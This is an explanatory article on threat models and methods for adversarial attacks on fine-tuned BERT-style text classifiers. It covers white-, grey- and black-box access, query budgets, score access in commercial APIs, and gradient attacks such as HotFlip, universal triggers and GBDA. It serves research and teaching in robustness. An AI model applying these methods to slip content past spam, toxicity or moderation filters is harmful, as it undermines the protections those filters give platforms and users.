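# Black-box and white-box threat models for adversarial attacks on fine-tuned text classifiers

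## Fine-tuned text classifiers, adversarial examples and threat models

A text classifier is a program that gives each text one label from a fixed set. For example, a sentiment classifier labels a film review as positive or negative, and a topic classifier labels a news item with a heading such as World or Business. Developers often build a classifier by taking a language model already trained on a large body of general text and training it further on labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning. Large generative models can also classify text, but *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026), which weighed accuracy against delay and cost, recommends fine-tuned models as the default when the set of labels does not change.

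A classifier can be accurate on ordinary text and still fail on text edited to fool it. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) traces this weakness back to attacks on linear spam filters in 2004 and 2005. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, dates the first effective method of attacking neural networks, including image classifiers, to 2013. Attacks had reached neural text classifiers by 2016, when *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* described one on a network that classified film reviews.

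### From tokens to scores

Many of the classifiers that researchers have attacked are based on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training, to which the model adds numbers that encode the token's position. The encoder, a stack of 12 layers in the smaller version of BERT, then recalculates each token's numbers using the tokens on both sides. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, place a special marker before the first token and use the marker's final vector of 768 numbers to represent the whole text.

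The classification layer comes last. It multiplies that vector, *h*, by a matrix of weights, *W*, which has one row for each label. The result is one number per label, the logit *z*. A function named softmax then converts the logits into scores that are all positive and add up to 1:

$$z = Wh, \qquad p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The model predicts the label with the highest score. Papers often call the scores confidences or probabilities, but a score of 0.92 does not guarantee that the model is right 92 times in 100.

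A fine-tuned sentiment model might label the five-word review "a slow but moving film" positive with a score of 0.92. (This and all later figures for this review are invented for illustration.) Logits of 1.44 for positive and −1.00 for negative would produce that score, as would any other pair in which the positive logit is 2.44 higher, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

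Training a classifier requires a measure of how wrong its scores are, usually the loss −ln *p*, where *p* is the score of the correct label. The example review has a loss of about 0.08. If its positive score fell to 0.5, the point at which a two-label model changes its answer, the loss would be about 0.69. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the labelled examples. An attacker leaves the weights unchanged and edits the text to raise the loss.

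Devlin and colleagues first trained BERT to fill in hidden words in about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning adds only *W*, which for two labels is 1,536 numbers, to the 110 million already in the smaller model. As *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* (2019) also describes, training adjusts all of these numbers together, so the finished classifier can differ from its base model throughout.

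The base model and its tokenizer are usually public. Devlin and colleagues released theirs for anyone to build on. In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, on 4,459 text messages from a public spam collection. After a single pass through the data, it classified 98.75% of the held-out messages correctly. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own customers' messages has good reason to keep both the messages and the resulting weights private. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the parameters of commercial language services as proprietary. An outsider may therefore have a good idea of which base model a classifier uses without having its fine-tuned weights.

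### What counts as an adversarial example

An adversarial example is a text edited so that the model's label changes but the true label does not. Suppose someone replaces "moving" with "touching" in the example review and the model now labels it negative. A reader would still consider the review favourable, so the edited text is an adversarial example. If the new word were "boring", the negative label would be correct and the edited text would not be an adversarial example.

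Ebrahimi and colleagues changed single letters in news items to mislead their topic classifier, which predates BERT and works letter by letter. The classifier labelled an item about the centenary of Soweto, a township in South Africa, as World with a score of 57%. Changing the last letter of the word "mood" switched the label to Science and Technology with a score of 95%, although a reader would not think the typo changed the article's topic. The classifier was unsure of this item to begin with, but in a second example a single stray capital letter switched the label from World at 75% to Business at 94%.

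These edits attack a deployed model through its inputs, which Vassilev and colleagues call evasion. Poisoning attacks instead corrupt the training data before the model is trained.

An attack program can check the first condition by running the model, but the second is harder to check because it depends on how human readers would label the text. Ebrahimi and colleagues had crowd workers label 600 news items, half of them edited. Median accuracy was 87.49% on the clean items and 85.71% on the edited ones, so the edits mostly preserved the true label. Even on clean text, the readers disagreed with the dataset about one time in eight, so the dataset's labels are not entirely reliable as true labels. Having people check every edit is practical for few attacks, and most papers replace the second condition with one that a program can compute. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye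 and colleagues, 2019) gives the general form, in which the edited input *x′* must lie within a small distance ε of the original *x* under some measure *D*, that is, *D(x, x′)* ≤ ε. This assumes that such a small change does not alter the true class.

The assumption that a small change preserves the correct label is often reasonable for images but less reliable for text, where changing one word can reverse the meaning of a review. Ebrahimi and colleagues give the example of changing "good" to "bad", after which they would expect the model to give a different label. Later attacks on text therefore add similarity scores and grammar checks.

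The definition does not require an adversarial example to be grammatical. *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* reports a negative review beginning "I wouldn't rent this one" that the network misclassified after "Excellent" replaced "I". The result is ungrammatical, but a reader would still call it a bad review, so both conditions hold. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced the widely used TextFooler attack, is stricter. Human readers should give the altered text the same label, find the same meaning in it, and find its language natural and grammatical. The last two requirements are best treated as limits on what the attacker may do, which belong in the threat model.

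Definitions also differ on which inputs an attack can start from. Zhu and colleagues require only that the model's label for the edited text differ from its label for the original. Under this definition, if a two-label model misclassified a review, an edit that made the classification correct would count as an attack. Carlini and colleagues note that many papers avoid this by starting only from inputs that the model classifies correctly, and the measures below follow that practice.

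### Goal, knowledge and capability

A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini and colleagues use the same three headings. Changing any one of the three can change the outcome of a test on the same classifier, which is called the victim model.

An attacker may want any error or one particular error. In the notation of *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), an untargeted attack on a classifier *C* succeeds when *C(x′)* ≠ *y*, where *y* is the true label, and a targeted attack succeeds only when *C(x′)* = *y\**, the label that the attacker chose. With two labels, these goals are equivalent. With four news topics, the targeted attack is harder because two of the three possible errors no longer count. The direction of the error can also matter. A spammer gains when spam is classified as ordinary mail, but gains nothing from the reverse. Some evaluations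 also set a minimum score, as in the work of Ebrahimi and colleagues, who counted an error only if the wrong label reached a given score.

The attacker's knowledge ranges from the full set of weights (white-box access) to only the answers to submitted texts (black-box access). Capability covers which edits the attacker may make, how many of them, and how many texts the attacker may submit to the victim model (the query budget). Carlini and colleagues list the right to submit queries under knowledge, while Vassilev and colleagues list it under capability, but the choice matters little as long as the threat model includes it.

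Zhu and colleagues give a nearly complete threat model, but it sets no limit on the number of queries. Their attacker tries to cause any misclassification while preserving the meaning of the text. The attacker has no access to the victim model's parameters, architecture or training data, but can submit texts, read the returned labels and confidence scores, and substitute words.

The word "robust" has no definite meaning until a threat model specifies all three parts. Carlini and colleagues argue that a scientific claim must be one that some experiment could contradict, and that without a threat model, a claim of robustness tends to be either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. If nobody has said which edits are allowed, a critic can refute the claim with an absurd edit, and the model's owner can dismiss every successful attack as outside the claim's scope.

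Published findings on the robustness of text classifiers differ widely. Hummel and colleagues applied a short, preset series of edits to a small set of spam messages (a zero for the letter "o", extra spaces, a friendly closing phrase), and their spam classifier did not reclassify any of the messages as legitimate. The edits were never adapted to the model's answers, and Hummel and colleagues call the test a controlled evaluation, not an attack. TextFooler does adapt its edits, and *Is BERT Really Robust?* reports that it reduced the accuracy of almost all of its target models, including BERT, to below 10%. The two tests used different models and texts, so they do not isolate the cause of the difference. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) provides a cleaner comparison because it kept TextFooler as the attack but set stricter similarity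 limits on its edits. It concluded that BERT is a lot more robust than earlier work on attacks suggests.

The same caution applies to any ranking of attacks. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machine learning in physical systems, success rates cannot be compared directly when they come from different threat models or objectives.

### How papers measure an attack

Most evaluations report some or all of four figures. Suppose that a sentiment model labels 900 of 1,000 test reviews correctly and that an attack turns 720 of those 900 into errors. The attack success rate is the share of originally correct classifications that the attack turns into errors, here 720 out of 900, or 80%. After-attack accuracy is the share of all the test texts that the model still labels correctly, here 180 out of 1,000, or 18%. One follows from the other:

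after-attack accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

The success rate depends on which texts count as attempts. *Robust Lottery Tickets for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) divides the number of successes by the number of texts attempted. If the attempts included the 100 reviews that the model had already misclassified, the same 720 successes would give a rate of 72%.

The perturbation rate is the share of words in a text that the attack changes. Changing one word in "a slow but moving film" gives a rate of 20%, while the same rate in a 200-word review means changing 40 words, so the rate is hard to interpret without the length of the texts. It does help distinguish attacks that reduce accuracy to similar levels. TextFooler reduced its targets' accuracy to below 10% by changing less than 20% of the words. *BERT-ATTACK* (2020) also reports an average after-attack accuracy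 below 10%, but with less than 10% of the words changed, and finds that a few replacements were enough to fool the classifier in long reviews.

The query count is the average number of texts that the attacker submits to the victim model for each text under attack. *Robust Lottery Tickets for Pre-trained Language Models* takes a higher count as a sign that a model is harder to compromise. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that if two defences are otherwise equally robust, one that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second. Both positions are tenable, depending on the threat model. A tenfold higher count can stop an attacker who has a strict query budget, but without a budget it only makes the attack more expensive. Counts are also hard to compare between attacks with different levels of access to the model. *WADBERT* (2026),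 a study of a web-attack detector, gives this warning about an attack that uses the model's gradients as well as its outputs.

These figures trade off against each other. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) tested a new attack on film reviews. The attack lowered accuracy further than BAE, an established attack, but it needed just under twice as many queries and its edited texts were slightly less similar to the originals. Which attack is stronger depends on what the threat model allows.

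Robustness under a threat model is a worst-case property, meaning that a text is safe only if no permitted edit changes its predicted label. Carlini and colleagues point out that this worst case usually takes too much computation to find exactly. With 50 permitted substitutes for each word, even the five-word example has 51⁵ versions, about 345 million, and a real review has vastly more. An attack searches only a small part of that space, so it can fail on a text even when a successful edit exists. The after-attack accuracy in a paper is therefore an upper limit on the model's accuracy against the best attacker the threat model permits.

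## What white-box, grey-box and black-box attackers are assumed to know

Papers usually describe an attacker's knowledge as white-box, grey-box or black-box. Vassilev and colleagues define all three in the NIST taxonomy. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the machine-learning system, including its training data, architecture and hyperparameters (settings developers choose before training, such as the learning rate). A black-box attacker has minimal knowledge or none, and may be able to submit queries but has no other information about the model's training. A grey-box attacker's knowledge falls in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights, or the weights but not the training data.

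These definitions do not settle every case. For evasion, Vassilev and colleagues describe a white-box attacker as one who knows the architecture and parameters, without mentioning training data. Someone who downloads a fine-tuned sentiment classifier from a public library but cannot get its training reviews is therefore a grey-box attacker under the general definition and a white-box attacker under the second. The second definition suits evasion better, because anyone with the weights does not need the training texts to compute gradients, which show how the loss responds to changes in the input.

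Other papers define these categories differently. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) treats attacks with score access as black-box but notes that some people call them grey-box. *TextDecepter* (Saxena, 2020) counts attackers who have information about the training data as black-box, although NIST's definition excludes them. *Q-FAKER* (Na, Choi and Lee, 2025) uses "hard black-box" for an attacker who sees no output at all. That term is easily confused with "hard-label", which *SEP-Attack* (2026) and many other papers use for an attacker who sees only the top label.

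### Separating the assumptions

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, found similar inconsistencies in earlier work. One paper's black-box attacker knew all the features that the model used, while another's had only the raw data. To describe partial knowledge more precisely, they proposed four dimensions, whose initials spell FAIL:

- **Features:** the parts of the model's input that the attacker can read. For a BERT classifier these are the tokens, so this dimension covers the tokenizer and any preprocessing. A spam filter might also use the sender's history, which the spammer cannot see.
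- **Algorithm:** what the attacker knows about the learning method, the architecture and the weights.
- **Instances:** the labelled training examples that the attacker has.
- **Leverage:** the features that the attacker can change. A spammer can rewrite a message but not the sender's history.

Limits on resources, such as a maximum number of queries, come under a separate heading for constraints.

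Suciu and colleagues then examined published attacks one dimension at a time, checking whether the threat model set a limit and whether the experiments tested it. One evasion attack required complete knowledge of the model and did not need the training data, but its threat model did not mention features, so it left unstated what the attacker was assumed to know about the model's input. Their own experiments suggested that adversarial examples transfer between models less easily than earlier work had implied. None of their four test applications was a sentiment or topic classifier, so the size of that effect may differ for those classifiers.

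The framework needs two adjustments for fine-tuned text classifiers. It groups weights with architecture, but an attacker who knows the public base model may know the architecture without having the fine-tuned weights. It also has no dimension for the form of the output, so it doesn't distinguish score access from label-only access. The table below separates seven assumptions and shows what each kind of attacker has. The last three columns are forms of black-box access.

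| | White-box | Grey-box | Score access | Label-only access | No queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Usually not | No | No | No |
| Architecture | Yes | Often | No | No | No |
| Training data | Often, but gradients do not require it | Sometimes, in full or in part | No | No | No |
| Preprocessing | Yes | Varies | No, but the answers reflect it | No, but the answers reflect it | No |
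| Defences | Yes | Varies | No, but the answers reflect them | No, but the answers reflect them | No |
| Output | Everything the model computes | Varies | A score for every label | The top label | Nothing |
| Number of queries | Unlimited, on a private copy | Varies | Up to the query budget | Up to the query budget | None |

A "no" in the black-box columns means the attack has to work without that information, though a real attacker may have some of it. For example, someone who correctly guesses that a classifier is based on BERT can still run an attack that doesn't use the guess.

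### What a black-box attack still assumes

The two-sentence threat-model paragraph in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, the TextFooler paper, describes an attacker who does not know the model's architecture, parameters or training data, and can only submit texts and read the predictions and confidence scores. It covers four of the seven rows in the table, but does not mention preprocessing, defences or a limit on queries. The paper's algorithm and experiments depend on several further assumptions.

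One assumption is that the attacker knows the set of labels and what they mean. TextFooler takes the true label of each text as an input and tries to lower the model's score for it. The meaning is clear when the label is "positive", but an interface might return only a code such as "category 3". *Label Forensics* (2025) treats working out what such labels mean as a research problem. Its investigator sees only top labels and draws test sentences from a language model, a hierarchy of related words and a collection of harmful texts.

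Commercial services may also use different labels from the datasets in research papers. AWS's *SentimentScore*, a reference page for Amazon's text-analysis service Comprehend, lists four labels: positive, negative, neutral and mixed. If an edit changed the label of "a slow but moving film" from positive to mixed, the new label might be just as reasonable as the old one, in which case the attack would have achieved nothing.

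The attacker also needs repeatable answers. TextFooler ranks words by how much the scores change when it deletes each one, which works only if the same text receives roughly the same score each time. Suppose deleting "slow" from the example review raises its positive score from 0.92 to 0.93. If the service's scores varied by 0.02 between identical submissions, the attacker could not tell whether the word mattered. A fixed classifier normally gives the same answer each time, but its owner can replace the model during an attack or deliberately add noise. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025), which studied attacks on image models, describes a defence that adds a little random noise to neutralize many black-box adversarial examples.

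The number of queries can decide whether an attack is possible. Against BERT, TextFooler made an average of 166 queries per text on a dataset of film reviews (average length 20 words) and 4,403 on a fake-news dataset (885 words). Ye, Miao and colleagues, in *TextHoaxer*, argue that real systems usually restrict queries. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, add that queries cost money and that sending many similar texts can expose the attacker. Na and colleagues tested several attacks with a limit of ten queries per text on eight datasets covering spam, toxicity, disinformation and sensitive information. TextFooler's success rate was at most 0.2% on each. This is unsurprising, because TextFooler uses about one query per word to rank the words before replacing any.

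Tests of black-box attacks often use texts that closely resemble the victim model's training data. The TextFooler experiments used 1,000 random examples from each dataset's test set, and the victim model had been trained on the same dataset's training set. Saxena reused those examples, as did Ye and colleagues. TextFooler doesn't use the training data, so it would also run on other texts, but the published success rates may not apply to them. An attacker who cannot submit queries depends more on suitable data. Na and colleagues used none of the victim model's training data, but they needed a different labelled dataset for the same task to train a substitute model.

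### Hard cases

When a company fine-tunes a public model such as BERT and keeps the resulting weights secret, an outsider who knows the base model still has its architecture, tokenizer and starting weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so gradients computed from the starting weights differ from the victim model's. This partial knowledge is grey-box access under NIST's definition, whether or not the attacker can also query the model. Queries make a large difference, so a grey-box threat model should specify whether it allows them.

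Rounded scores still count as score access, but they can hide much of the information an attack relies on. Microsoft's training page *分析情緒* ("Analyse sentiment") shows a sample response with scores of 0.99 for positive, 0.01 for neutral and 0.00 for negative. In a two-label model, rounding to whole numbers would leave only the label. With rounding to two decimal places, a score of 0.99 could mean any gap between the logits from about 4.2 to 5.3, and every larger gap appears as 1.00. Near the point where the label changes, a score of 0.50 covers a range of only about 0.04. Someone attacking a very confident prediction might therefore replace several words before the displayed score moved, and then see the effect of each later edit.

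Other interfaces return scores for only the most likely labels, a practice *How stealthy is stealthy?* describes as common among image services. The top score is enough for an untargeted attack on a topic classifier, because the attacker only has to lower the correct label's score until another label overtakes it. A targeted attack is harder if the response omits the attacker's chosen label.

An attacker can have the model's weights without knowing how the whole system works. Suppose a spelling corrector, *c*, processes each text before it reaches the classifier, *f*, without the attacker's knowledge. The attacker looks for an edited text *x′* that makes *f(x′)* wrong, but the system computes *f(c(x′))*. Changing "moving" to "movng" might fool the classifier on its own, but the corrector would probably restore the word. Replacing it with "touching" would be more likely to work, because a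 spelling corrector would normally leave a correctly spelled word unchanged.

An attacker who has every weight but does not know about the corrector is grey-box under NIST's general definition, because white-box access requires full knowledge of the system, including its defences. Suciu and colleagues treat a similar defence, which simplifies the input in a way the attacker does not know, as a limit on the attacker's knowledge of the features. An outsider who can query the system but has no weights may do better, because each output reflects both the corrector and the classifier. More access to the model therefore does not always make an attacker stronger. An attacker who had the weights and learned of the corrector could remove the disadvantage by running the corrector and classifier together privately.

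Papers also disagree about how to classify an attacker who has the training data but cannot submit queries. Saxena classifies this attacker as black-box, while NIST uses grey-box. Under either label, the attacker can train a substitute model but cannot check whether an edit works before using it. The "hard black-box" setting of Na and colleagues does not give the attacker any of the victim model's training data.

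Na and colleagues tested a slightly weaker attacker, with data from a different dataset and only one attempt per text. The attack succeeded 54.6% and 43.3% of the time on two datasets of sensitive information, but only 5.1% and 0.7% of the time on two spam datasets. Even the higher rates may overstate its success, because the attack keeps half of the original sentence and generates the rest, a much larger edit than replacing a few words and one that could change the true label.

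### Whether real interfaces hide their scores

Papers on label-only attacks often argue that score access is unrealistic. In *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020) call the assumption that scores are available "not realistic". According to Ye and colleagues, developers deploy models through application programming interfaces (APIs), whose users cannot see label probabilities. Guo and colleagues (2026) write that "most real-world APIs do not provide confidence scores".

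The documentation of two large providers shows that API users can get scores. AWS's *DetectSentiment* returns a label and a score for each sentiment. Microsoft's *Sentiment cognitive skill (v3)* also returns a label, with scores for positive, neutral and negative. Microsoft's *Text Analytics API (v3.0)*, an older reference page, describes scores for the whole document and for each sentence in it. Sentence scores give an attacker more than document scores alone, since a single query could suggest which sentence to edit first. Saxena, who argues for label-only attacks, acknowledged in 2020 that the language APIs of Google, AWS and Microsoft's Azure all provided scores. Three providers are too few to show what most interfaces do, but they are enough to refute the claim that API users have no access to scores.

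Saxena argues more narrowly, and more convincingly, that a social media platform may use a classifier to detect toxic comments without showing its scores to the people who post them. Developers can often choose how much of a model's output to pass on. For example, AWS's *SentimentResponse* explains that the chatbot service Lex can return the label and scores from Comprehend, but only if sentiment analysis is switched on for the bot. Na and colleagues go further, arguing that outsiders can rarely see a model's own output, even when they can see what the surrounding system does. Someone whose comment disappears, for instance, may not know whether a classifier or a human moderator removed it.

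*Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) uses the generative models GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o as classifiers. It treats attacks on them as label-only because, by its account, they give final predictions without class probabilities.

Whether score access is realistic therefore depends on the attacker's interface. A developer who pays for a sentiment API can see its scores, but a person who posts a comment on a platform usually cannot. If the platform used a provider's standard model, an attacker could open an account with that provider, use the scores to find an edit that works, and then post the edited comment. That account would not give direct access to a model the platform had fine-tuned itself. The AWS and Microsoft pages describe ready-made sentiment services, so they are weak evidence about privately fine-tuned classifiers, whose owners can decide whether to return scores.

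## White-box attacks that use gradients

A white-box attacker computes the gradient of the loss, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each input number increases. Against an image classifier, the attacker can use the gradient almost directly, because the input numbers are pixel brightness values and slightly changing every pixel in the direction that raises the loss still produces an image.

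A word can't be changed by a small amount, because there is no word halfway between "moving" and "touching". The first numbers in a text classifier that can change gradually are the embeddings. Suppose, for simplicity, that each embedding has only two numbers, and that "moving" in "a slow but moving film" has the embedding (0.2, 0.9). If the gradient at that position is (0.5, −1.0), the loss rises when the first number goes up or the second goes down. Adding one-twentieth of the gradient to the embedding gives (0.225, 0.85), but no word has that embedding, so the attacker can't enter it as text. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (2016) trained classifiers on embeddings shifted in this way and acknowledged that, because the shifted embeddings match no word, the method was not intended as a defence against an attacker.

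One possible fix is to round the shifted embedding to the nearest real word. Suppose "touching" is at (0.3, 0.7) and "stirring" at (0.9, 0.4). The word nearest to (0.225, 0.85) is still "moving", so the text does not change. A step eight times as long ends at (0.4, 0.5), where the nearest word is "touching". Rounding favours words close to the end of the step, which are not necessarily the words that raise the loss most. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, tried rounding in a search for three words that would make a classifier label positive film reviews negative. The words chosen by rounding lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 91.0% to 68.0%, while words chosen with the estimate described below lowered it to 8.6%.

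### Estimating the effect of a swap

HotFlip, the attack that Ebrahimi and colleagues published in 2017, considers only real tokens and estimates how much each swap would raise the loss. Let *J* be the loss as a function of the embedding at position *i*, with the rest of the text fixed, and let *g* be its gradient there. For a small displacement *δ* from the embedding of the current token *a*, calculus gives the straight-line approximation *J*(*e*ₐ + *δ*) ≈ *J*(*e*ₐ) + *g* · *δ*. Replacing token *a* with token *b* displaces the embedding by the difference between the two, so

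$$\text{estimated gain in loss} = g_i \cdot (e_b - e_a)$$

Ebrahimi and colleagues derive the estimate from one-hot vectors, which have a 1 for the current token and a 0 for every other token. A model finds a token's embedding by multiplying its one-hot vector by the embedding matrix, so the derivative for entry *b* is *g* · *e_b*. Subtracting the derivative for *a* gives the formula above. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) writes this formula in terms of embeddings. The position embeddings that BERT adds are the same for both tokens, so they cancel out.

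In the example, the estimated gain for "touching" is 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.2) − 1.0 × (0.7 − 0.9), which is 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25. For "stirring" it is 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.2) − 1.0 × (0.4 − 0.9), which is 0.35 + 0.50 = 0.85. Adding these gains to the review's original loss of about 0.08 gives an estimated loss of 0.33 with "touching" and 0.93 with "stirring". Only the loss with "stirring" passes 0.69, the point at which the label changes. The attacker therefore tries "stirring" first and runs the classifier once on "a slow but stirring film" to find the true loss.

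### Where the estimate misleads

The gradient describes how the loss changes near the current embedding, but replacing a word can move the embedding a long way. "Stirring" is about 0.86 from "moving", while "touching" is 0.22 away. The estimated change in loss grows in proportion to distance along a given direction, so distant words often rank highly even though the linear approximation is least reliable for them.

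Suppose the forward pass gives "a slow but stirring film" a positive score of 0.70. Its loss is 0.36, and the label does not change. If the version with "touching" scores 0.42, the loss is 0.87 and the model labels the review negative. "Touching" was second on the list, so an attacker who tested only the top-ranked word would have missed a successful edit.

In *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024) measured how often this kind of ranking is right. The gradient ranked the actual best token first only 9% of the time and in the top ten 58% of the time. They tested dense retrievers, which match search queries to passages by comparing vectors, so the percentages may differ for classifiers. The results are still a good reason to test several top candidates, as Wallace and colleagues do by comparing the actual losses of the top candidates for each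 position.

A model's owner can also make the gradient misleading. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020) altered a sentiment model so that its gradients pointed to the first token of the text, whether or not that token mattered. HotFlip needed only one swap to change the original model's prediction on 31.7% of the reviews. Against the altered model, it usually wasted its first swap on the first token, and it needed two swaps on 31.4% of the reviews. The alteration slowed the attack but did not remove the model's weakness. A related problem is gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients uninformative.

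### What the gradient saves

A rough ranking is useful because exact testing takes so much computation. If each word of the five-word review is one token and the vocabulary has 30,000 tokens, there are about 150,000 possible single swaps, and each takes one forward pass to test exactly. Ranking them all by gradient takes only one forward pass, one backward pass, and a multiplication of the gradient by each embedding. For every model that Wallace and colleagues considered, doing that multiplication for the whole vocabulary took less computation than one forward pass.

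The saving is larger when an attack needs several swaps. The gradient changes after each swap, so adding up the gains estimated on the original text ignores how the swaps affect one another. HotFlip recalculates the gradient after every swap and uses beam search, which extends several of the most promising partial edits at each step. A greedy search extends only the best one and can miss a swap that helps only in combination with another.

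According to Ebrahimi and colleagues, a gradient-guided search that keeps *b* partial edits and allows up to *r* swaps needs *O*(*br*) forward passes and as many backward passes. Exact testing needs *O*(*brL*|*V*|) forward passes, where *L* is the number of tokens in the text and |*V*| is the vocabulary size. With ten partial edits, three swaps and the five-word review, the gradient-guided search needs roughly 30 passes of each kind, compared with 4.5 million forward passes for exact testing. Checking the ten top-ranked swaps for each partial edit would add about 300 forward passes.

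An attack's success rate also depends on how it divides its forward passes among positions and tokens. Su and colleagues describe a version of HotFlip, used against retrievers, that picks a position at random and tests many tokens there. With a limit of 150 candidates for a 30-token passage, they instead tested the five top-ranked tokens at every position, which raised the success rate on both of their main datasets against one of the retrievers. The original HotFlip formula already compares swaps at all positions, so this change partly restores what the later version dropped.

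*White-to-Black* (2019) points out that HotFlip still needs more computation as the beam grows and that it must start from scratch on each text. Wallace and colleagues address the second problem by averaging the gradient over a batch of texts to search for a single phrase that works on many inputs. They excluded words that express sentiment. Placing "zoning tapping fiennes" before positive film reviews reduced a sentiment classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. A single word reduced it to 46%, and ten words to 13%.

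### HotFlip's own results

HotFlip's main victim model was originally the letter-by-letter news classifier from the Soweto example, a network with convolutional and recurrent layers. The "tokens" that HotFlip swapped were therefore letters and symbols. None of the original victim models was a fine-tuned transformer. HotFlip could also insert or delete a character by treating the resulting shift of the later characters as a series of swaps. Ebrahimi and colleagues did not allow changes that produced another word in the vocabulary, because such changes are more likely to alter the meaning.

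HotFlip's two best-known figures come from separate tests. In one, it could swap, insert or delete up to 10% of the characters. It changed 4.18% of the characters on average to produce a wrong label with a score of at least 0.5, and it still succeeded on more than 90% of the items when the wrong label had to score at least 0.9. The other test used all 7,600 test items, allowed only character swaps and counted any wrong label as a success. HotFlip succeeded on 98.16% of those items. The paper's test with crowd workers suggested that such edits mostly preserve the true label.

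HotFlip did better than an attacker who queried the classifier with random character changes. This shows that gradients are better than random guesses, but it is little evidence of how they compare with black-box attacks in which the attacker uses the model's answers to choose edits.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also retrained the classifier on attacked texts. HotFlip's success rate was 98.16% before retraining. It fell to 69.32% with training on HotFlip's own examples, 87.43% with training on shifted character embeddings, and 95.63% with training on random character changes. HotFlip's examples, which are real edits chosen by gradient, gave the most protection, but the test attack was also HotFlip.

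HotFlip was much less successful at the word level. The target was a convolutional network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. A replacement had to have the same part of speech as the original word and an embedding with a cosine similarity above 0.8 to the original's. It could not be another form of the same word, and common function words could not be replaced. With one or two swaps, Ebrahimi and colleagues could create only 41 adversarial examples, for 2% of the reviews that the model had classified correctly. In one example, replacing "good" with "terrific" in a remark about the film's name made the model label a negative review as positive. They concluded that such examples are too scarce to pose much of a threat to word-level models.

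The gap between 98% and 2% can't be attributed to the meaning constraints alone, because the task, the model and the number of permitted changes also differed. A small typo can greatly change how a character-level model represents a word, which may explain part of the gap. When "local" became "loral", the closest words in the model's representation included "moral" and "coral". A word-level model would treat "loral" as unknown, while BERT's tokenizer would break it into pieces in its vocabulary. Neither HotFlip result therefore indicates how well the attack would work against fine-tuned BERT.

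### GBDA: changing probabilities instead of words

*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) introduces GBDA (gradient-based distributional attack). GBDA uses many small gradient steps to adjust the probability of each token at each position, then draws real texts from those probabilities.

For a text of *n* tokens and a vocabulary of size *V*, the attack keeps a table Θ with *n* rows and *V* columns. Applying softmax to row *i* gives a set of token probabilities, *π_i*. In place of a single token's embedding, the classifier receives the average of all the embeddings, weighted by these probabilities:

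$$e(\pi_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{V} \pi_{ij}\, e(j)$$

If the probabilities at the fourth position are 70% for "moving", 20% for "touching" and 10% for "stirring", the average embedding is (0.29, 0.81). No word has this embedding either, but the attacker can still draw a real word from these probabilities. The table starts with a value of 12 or 15 for each original token and 0 for every other token. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, this gives the original word a starting probability of about 84% or 99%.

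A weighted average can fool the classifier even when none of the words in it would. The optimisation therefore needs inputs that resemble actual draws, but drawing a token is a jump with no useful gradient. GBDA gets around this with the Gumbel-softmax, a smooth imitation of a random draw:

$$\tilde{\pi}_{ij} = \frac{e^{(\Theta_{ij} + g_{ij})/T}}{\sum_v e^{(\Theta_{iv} + g_{iv})/T}}$$

Here *g_ij* is random noise drawn from a Gumbel distribution, and *T* is the temperature. Because of the noise, the token that gets the most weight varies between draws. A low temperature gives nearly all the weight to one token, so the average is close to a real embedding, but the formula stays smooth enough for gradients to pass through it.

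GBDA then adjusts the table to reduce the sum of three terms:

$$\text{margin loss} + \lambda_{\text{lm}} \times \text{fluency penalty} + \lambda_{\text{sim}} \times \text{similarity penalty}$$

The margin loss is the logit of the true label, minus the highest other logit, plus a chosen margin κ, with negative results set to zero. For the example review, whose logits are 1.44 and −1.00, a κ of 5 gives a margin loss of 7.44. The loss reaches zero once a wrong label leads by 5, after which it no longer pushes the classifier further. The fluency penalty is higher for text that a language model finds improbable. The similarity penalty is 1 minus BERTScore, which compares each original token with its closest match in the edited text, using vectors that reflect context.

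GBDA's fluency and similarity penalties discourage bad edits but don't forbid them. GBDA can still make an edit that scores poorly on either one if the edit reduces the margin loss enough. HotFlip's word-level rules, by contrast, exclude certain swaps completely.

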